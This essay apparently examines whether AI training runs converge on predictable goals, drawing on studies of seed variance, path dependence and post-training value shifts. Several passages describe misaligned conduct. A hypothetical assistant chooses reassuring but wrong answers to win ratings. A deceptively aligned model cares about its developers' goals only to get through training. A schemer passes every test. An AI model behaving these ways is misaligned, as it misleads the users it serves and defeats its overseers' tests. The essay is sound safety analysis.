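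Unfamiliar situations matter most for safety. If someone flicked black pellets past the frog, it would starve if it was after dots but not if it was after flies. So even for a goal reductionist, it still matters whether runs learn the same goals, meaning whether they behave alike on unfamiliar inputs. The 100 copies of BERT sometimes behaved differently on such inputs.

### Shared representations and the space of minds

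Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that the space of possible minds is so large that two AI designs could have less in common than a person and a petunia. In 2025, the writer John David Pressman argued that evidence about the representations models learn undermines this in practice. Models trained on data about the same physical world learn similar features, and researchers can translate between the embeddings of different text models without paired examples. Pressman suggests that models mostly diverge in their last layers, which adapt the shared features to a particular task.

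The translation results come from embedding models that are tiny by current standards, so applying them to the most capable systems is an extrapolation. The models also learned from similar human text, and most are transformers. Their similarity is therefore weak evidence about the rest of the space of possible minds. It is better evidence about what developers will probably build with current methods, which is the more urgent question. Pressman also concedes that a vast space of goals remains. A developer could attach a strong world model to a planning program with a crude objective, and the world model would work well for that objective.

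Critics also cite Roon's remark, reported by The Decoder, that a model's personality changes from run to run. One answer is that reinforcement learning amplifies chance differences early in training more than pretraining does. This protects the claim about pretraining, but it means the evidence on representations applies less to systems whose training includes a larger share of reinforcement learning.

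*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) describes language models that learn to play games in which players can cooperate or defect. In one game, two seeds ended with the average reward of players who always defect, while the others learned to earn more. Some of this difference came from a breakdown in training rather than from different social strategies, because the two weaker runs had also developed a numerical mismatch that spoiled their training updates, and their models often stopped following the required format.

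*Why2Speak* (2026), a study of faithful reasoning, compares a reward for accuracy with a reward for faithfulness, using three seeds for each. Its measure of how strongly behavior depends on reasoning was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 with the accuracy reward, and +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063 with the faithfulness reward. The averages differ by about 0.06, but the accuracy runs differ from one another by up to 0.18. Comparing only the third run of each would have reversed the ranking of the two rewards.

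### Convergence as program search

Zach Furman argued in 2026 that convergence supports another picture of deep learning, as a practical form of program synthesis. On this view, training searches for simple programs, built from reusable parts, that explain the data. Runs converge because few programs do this well, much as separate engineering traditions could each arrive at the arch. Furman allows that runs may reach a family of related programs instead of a single one, and that the biases of SGD may partly explain the convergence. The hypothesis has two large gaps. Nobody has precisely defined "program" for a network whose weights vary continuously, and nobody has explained how small local steps could find simple programs when searching for them directly takes exponentially long.

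Furman's ideal is Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which gives short programs more weight. Bensinger's random plans are weighted similarly, so both sides can use the same evidence. If training finds short programs that fit the data, independent runs will tend to agree. Pressman can take this agreement as a sign that networks learn the real structure of the world in a common form. Bensinger can accept the agreement too, because he argues that most short plans for a sufficiently ambitious result are dangerous. Runs would agree just as much if the distribution were concentrated on one harmful program as if it were concentrated on a harmless one.

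### Path dependence

Evan Hubinger and Vivek Hebbar, who work on AI safety, use "path dependence" to mean how strongly a model's behavior depends on small details of its training and on how that training unfolds. They divide it into questions about how much runs differ when only the seed changes or when the setup changes slightly, whether the outcomes fall into distinct clusters, whether a half-trained model can be used to predict the final one, and whether circuits that form early survive. They suspect that the answers are correlated but have no proof.

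If path dependence is high, a developer who finds a half-trained model honest can expect it to stay honest, and an early correction can have a large effect. But two laboratories using almost the same method may get different models. If path dependence is low, the laboratories will get similar models, but later training may remove the properties that an early test found.

In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger leaned slightly toward low path dependence but thought high path dependence was also possible. He supported low path dependence with the results of Mingard and colleagues and with grokking, where a network eventually finds the exact algorithm whatever it did before. His evidence for high path dependence was the BERT copies and the erratic results of reinforcement learning. Grokking is weaker evidence than it seems, because networks that learn modular addition share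 a family of algorithms but differ in the frequencies they use.

Agreement across seeds doesn't settle whether learned goals are predictable either. In an online exchange about Hubinger and Hebbar's definition of path dependence, one commenter described a network with two layers of 500 neurons that learned to separate two classes of points. Penalizing large weights for only the first 100 steps or so changed the boundary between the classes, and the difference lasted for at least 5,000 further steps. The commenter argued that all but about one in 10¹⁵ random starts could lead to one endpoint while a simple nudge led to another. Selecting an outcome that rare takes only about 50 bits, since 2⁵⁰ is about 10¹⁵, and a deliberate change to training can easily supply that much. The other side accepted this but did not want to call it path dependence, because the path hardly matters for the runs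 that would normally occur. As a safety test, repeating a run with new seeds can reveal accidents, but not what happens when a competitor or saboteur changes the training recipe.

*a few thoughts on hyperparams for a better learning theory* gives a reason to doubt that runs with similar losses have learned the same things. Suppose a network learns each of 10,000 possible skills independently with a probability of 50%. A run will then learn about 5,000 skills, with a standard deviation of only 50, so all runs will have nearly the same loss. Yet two runs will share only about 2,500 skills, half of what each has learned. The essay also argues that the path to a solution matters more than the solution's surroundings, just as a crater with a valley leading into it collects far more water than one without, even if the two are equally deep and look identical at the bottom. The mathematician Simon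 Pepin Lehalleur replied that the weights may depend heavily on the path while the function depends on it very little. The small language models of van der Wal and colleagues fall between these two positions, since they have nearly equal accuracy but only partly agree on individual answers.

The order of training stages can matter even when the outcome is repeatable. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans give different answers. They trained the base model Llama-3.1-8B on eleven mixtures of the two sides' answers, and its agreement with the Democratic side ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, depending on the mixture. They then tried to undo the preferences with further training:

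- A second round of training on example answers brought every model back to an even balance, as long as the new mixture was close to even.
- DPO, which trains a model to prefer one answer in a pair over the other, left the models near their original preference when the new mixture was even.
- For some starting models, sequences that included reinforcement learning could not restore the balance with any mixture.

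Swapping the order of DPO and reinforcement learning also changed how much a model amplified the imbalance in its data, but for a given order the results were similar across three seeds. A developer could have predicted them from the data and the order of the stages, but not from the data alone.

Training history also affected how firmly a model held its preference. In one attempt to override the models' answers, those that leaned Republican at the end but had been neutral after the first stage changed 10% of their answers, while those that had leaned Republican from the start changed 2%. Some of this gap may be because the second group leaned more strongly Republican by the end.

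### One world model, two goals

Even perfectly shared knowledge leaves goals open. Take the two automated assistants from earlier, one aiming to solve customers' problems and the other to get high ratings. Suppose that both predict the same consequences for the two answers they could give to a difficult customer:

| | Solves the problem | Gets a high rating |
|---|---|---|
| Correct but unwelcome answer | 90% | 60% |
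| Reassuring answer | 30% | 90% |

The two assistants have identical world models, including their representations of the customer, the problem and the likely rating, but the first gives the correct answer and the second gives the reassuring one.

An assistant could also have a mixed goal, with weight w on solving the problem and 1 − w on the rating. The correct answer is then worth 0.6 + 0.3w and the reassuring one 0.9 − 0.6w, so the correct answer wins when w is above 1/3. Assistants with weights of 0.4 and 1 both give the correct answer despite having quite different goals, while a slightly lower weight of 0.3 leads to the reassuring answer. Training won't determine w if, in every training conversation, one answer is better both at solving the problem and on the rating.

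In the exchange between Pope and his critics, a commenter made the same point using AIXI, a theoretical agent that combines Solomonoff's predictor with a reward. All AIXI agents have the same world model, but those with different rewards would make different plans and might well destroy one another. The commenter was defending the view that language models think much as people do, but agreed that a shared world model isn't enough for shared goals.

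More thorough training may not remove the gap. In the game CoinRun, moving the coin around during training teaches an agent that the coin matters, and Hubinger expects that sufficiently varied training will force any successful model to understand what its developers want. But a model could understand this fully and care about it only as a means of getting through training. In an analogy Hubinger borrows from Ajeya Cotra, a child who has inherited a company must choose someone to run it. A candidate who wants to help and one who plans to take over will both interview very well, and both need to know what the child hopes to hear.

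Knowledge and goals are less separate in language models than in AIXI. Human writing is full of plans and value judgments, so a model that learns to continue it also learns many ways of pursuing goals. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), from OpenAI, suggests that pretraining may teach a model a range of personas, that a little further training may bring one out, and that reinforcement learning may entrench it. Training on beneficial traits in a single domain improved the models' behavior on a wide range of alignment tests unlike the training tasks. If this account is right, pretraining on similar text could make the range of personas predictable, but which one emerges would depend on later training. Liu and colleagues' models, which moved from one end of the political scale to the other as their data changed, fit this account well.

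The maze agents of Ramanauskas and Şimşek show that the choice can also depend on chance. Trained agents reached an object in about 4 steps, compared with 96 for random agents, so most had clearly mastered the maze, whichever object they pursued. The researchers warn that an explanation of one trained model's behavior might not hold for the same model retrained with another seed.

### Predictable flaws

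Learned goals can be predictable without being good. Suppose that a training method has a 10% chance of producing a system with some dangerous flaw. If ten runs are independent, there is a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) that at least one system has the flaw, but only a one in ten billion chance that all ten do. If the runs converge completely, either all ten systems have the flaw or none do, and the chance that all do is 10%.

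If runs were independent, developers could discard a flawed model and train again with a new seed, which would work nine times out of ten. They could also have one model check another, since both would be flawed only 1% of the time. If runs converged completely, neither precaution would help, and developers would have to change the data or the reward. But whatever they learned from studying one model would apply to the next.

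*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a harmless version of this problem, in which OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and similar creatures in metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. With GPT-5.4, the company noticed that the habit was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. These users received 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as everyone else. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward meant to encourage that personality favored answers that mentioned creatures.

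The habit of mentioning goblins also spread to answers without the Nerdy setting, and it was probably reinforced when some of the model's own goblin-filled outputs were reused as training examples. GPT-5.5 had already started training when OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4, although it never had the Nerdy personality. The recurrence led OpenAI to suspect that something in its training was amplifying the habit. But these models shared data and rewards, so the case shows how a flaw can recur through shared training and offers little evidence about whether independent runs converge.

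The habit was also easy to see. If every run converged on a schemer that passed all available tests, testing one run would wrongly reassure developers about the rest.

### Observations that would favor each side

Experiments could narrow the disagreement about whether goals are predictable:

| Experiment | Result that favors predictable goals | Result that favors unpredictable goals |
|---|---|---|
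| Pretrain several models from different seeds, give them the same further training, and test them where the reward left two goals tied | Nearly all make the same choice | They split, as the maze agents did |
| Change the reward briefly early in training, then restore it | The effect fades | The effect lasts |
| Build a detector for a hidden goal from one run's internals and apply it to another run | It works without adjustment | It works only on the first run |

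The first experiment is the most direct, but it needs enough runs to catch rare outcomes. If 1% of runs learned a different goal, 20 runs would miss it 82% of the time. A lasting effect in the second experiment would be evidence that goals can't be predicted from the data and reward alone, though someone who knew the whole training history might still predict them, as with Liu and colleagues' models.

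To test the random-program picture, researchers could instead sample small agents at random, keep those that earn full reward, and see how often each goal appears among them. If trained agents had the same goals at the same rates, training would resemble the volume-weighted draw in this respect too. If they reliably learned goals that were rare in the sample, that would support Pope's objection.

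None of these results would show that the goals are good. To show that, researchers would have to test whether models still act as their developers intended when a different action would better serve some other goal and the models have no sign that anyone is watching. Higher similarity scores between representations would not help much with either question, since the two assistants in the example would get a perfect score.
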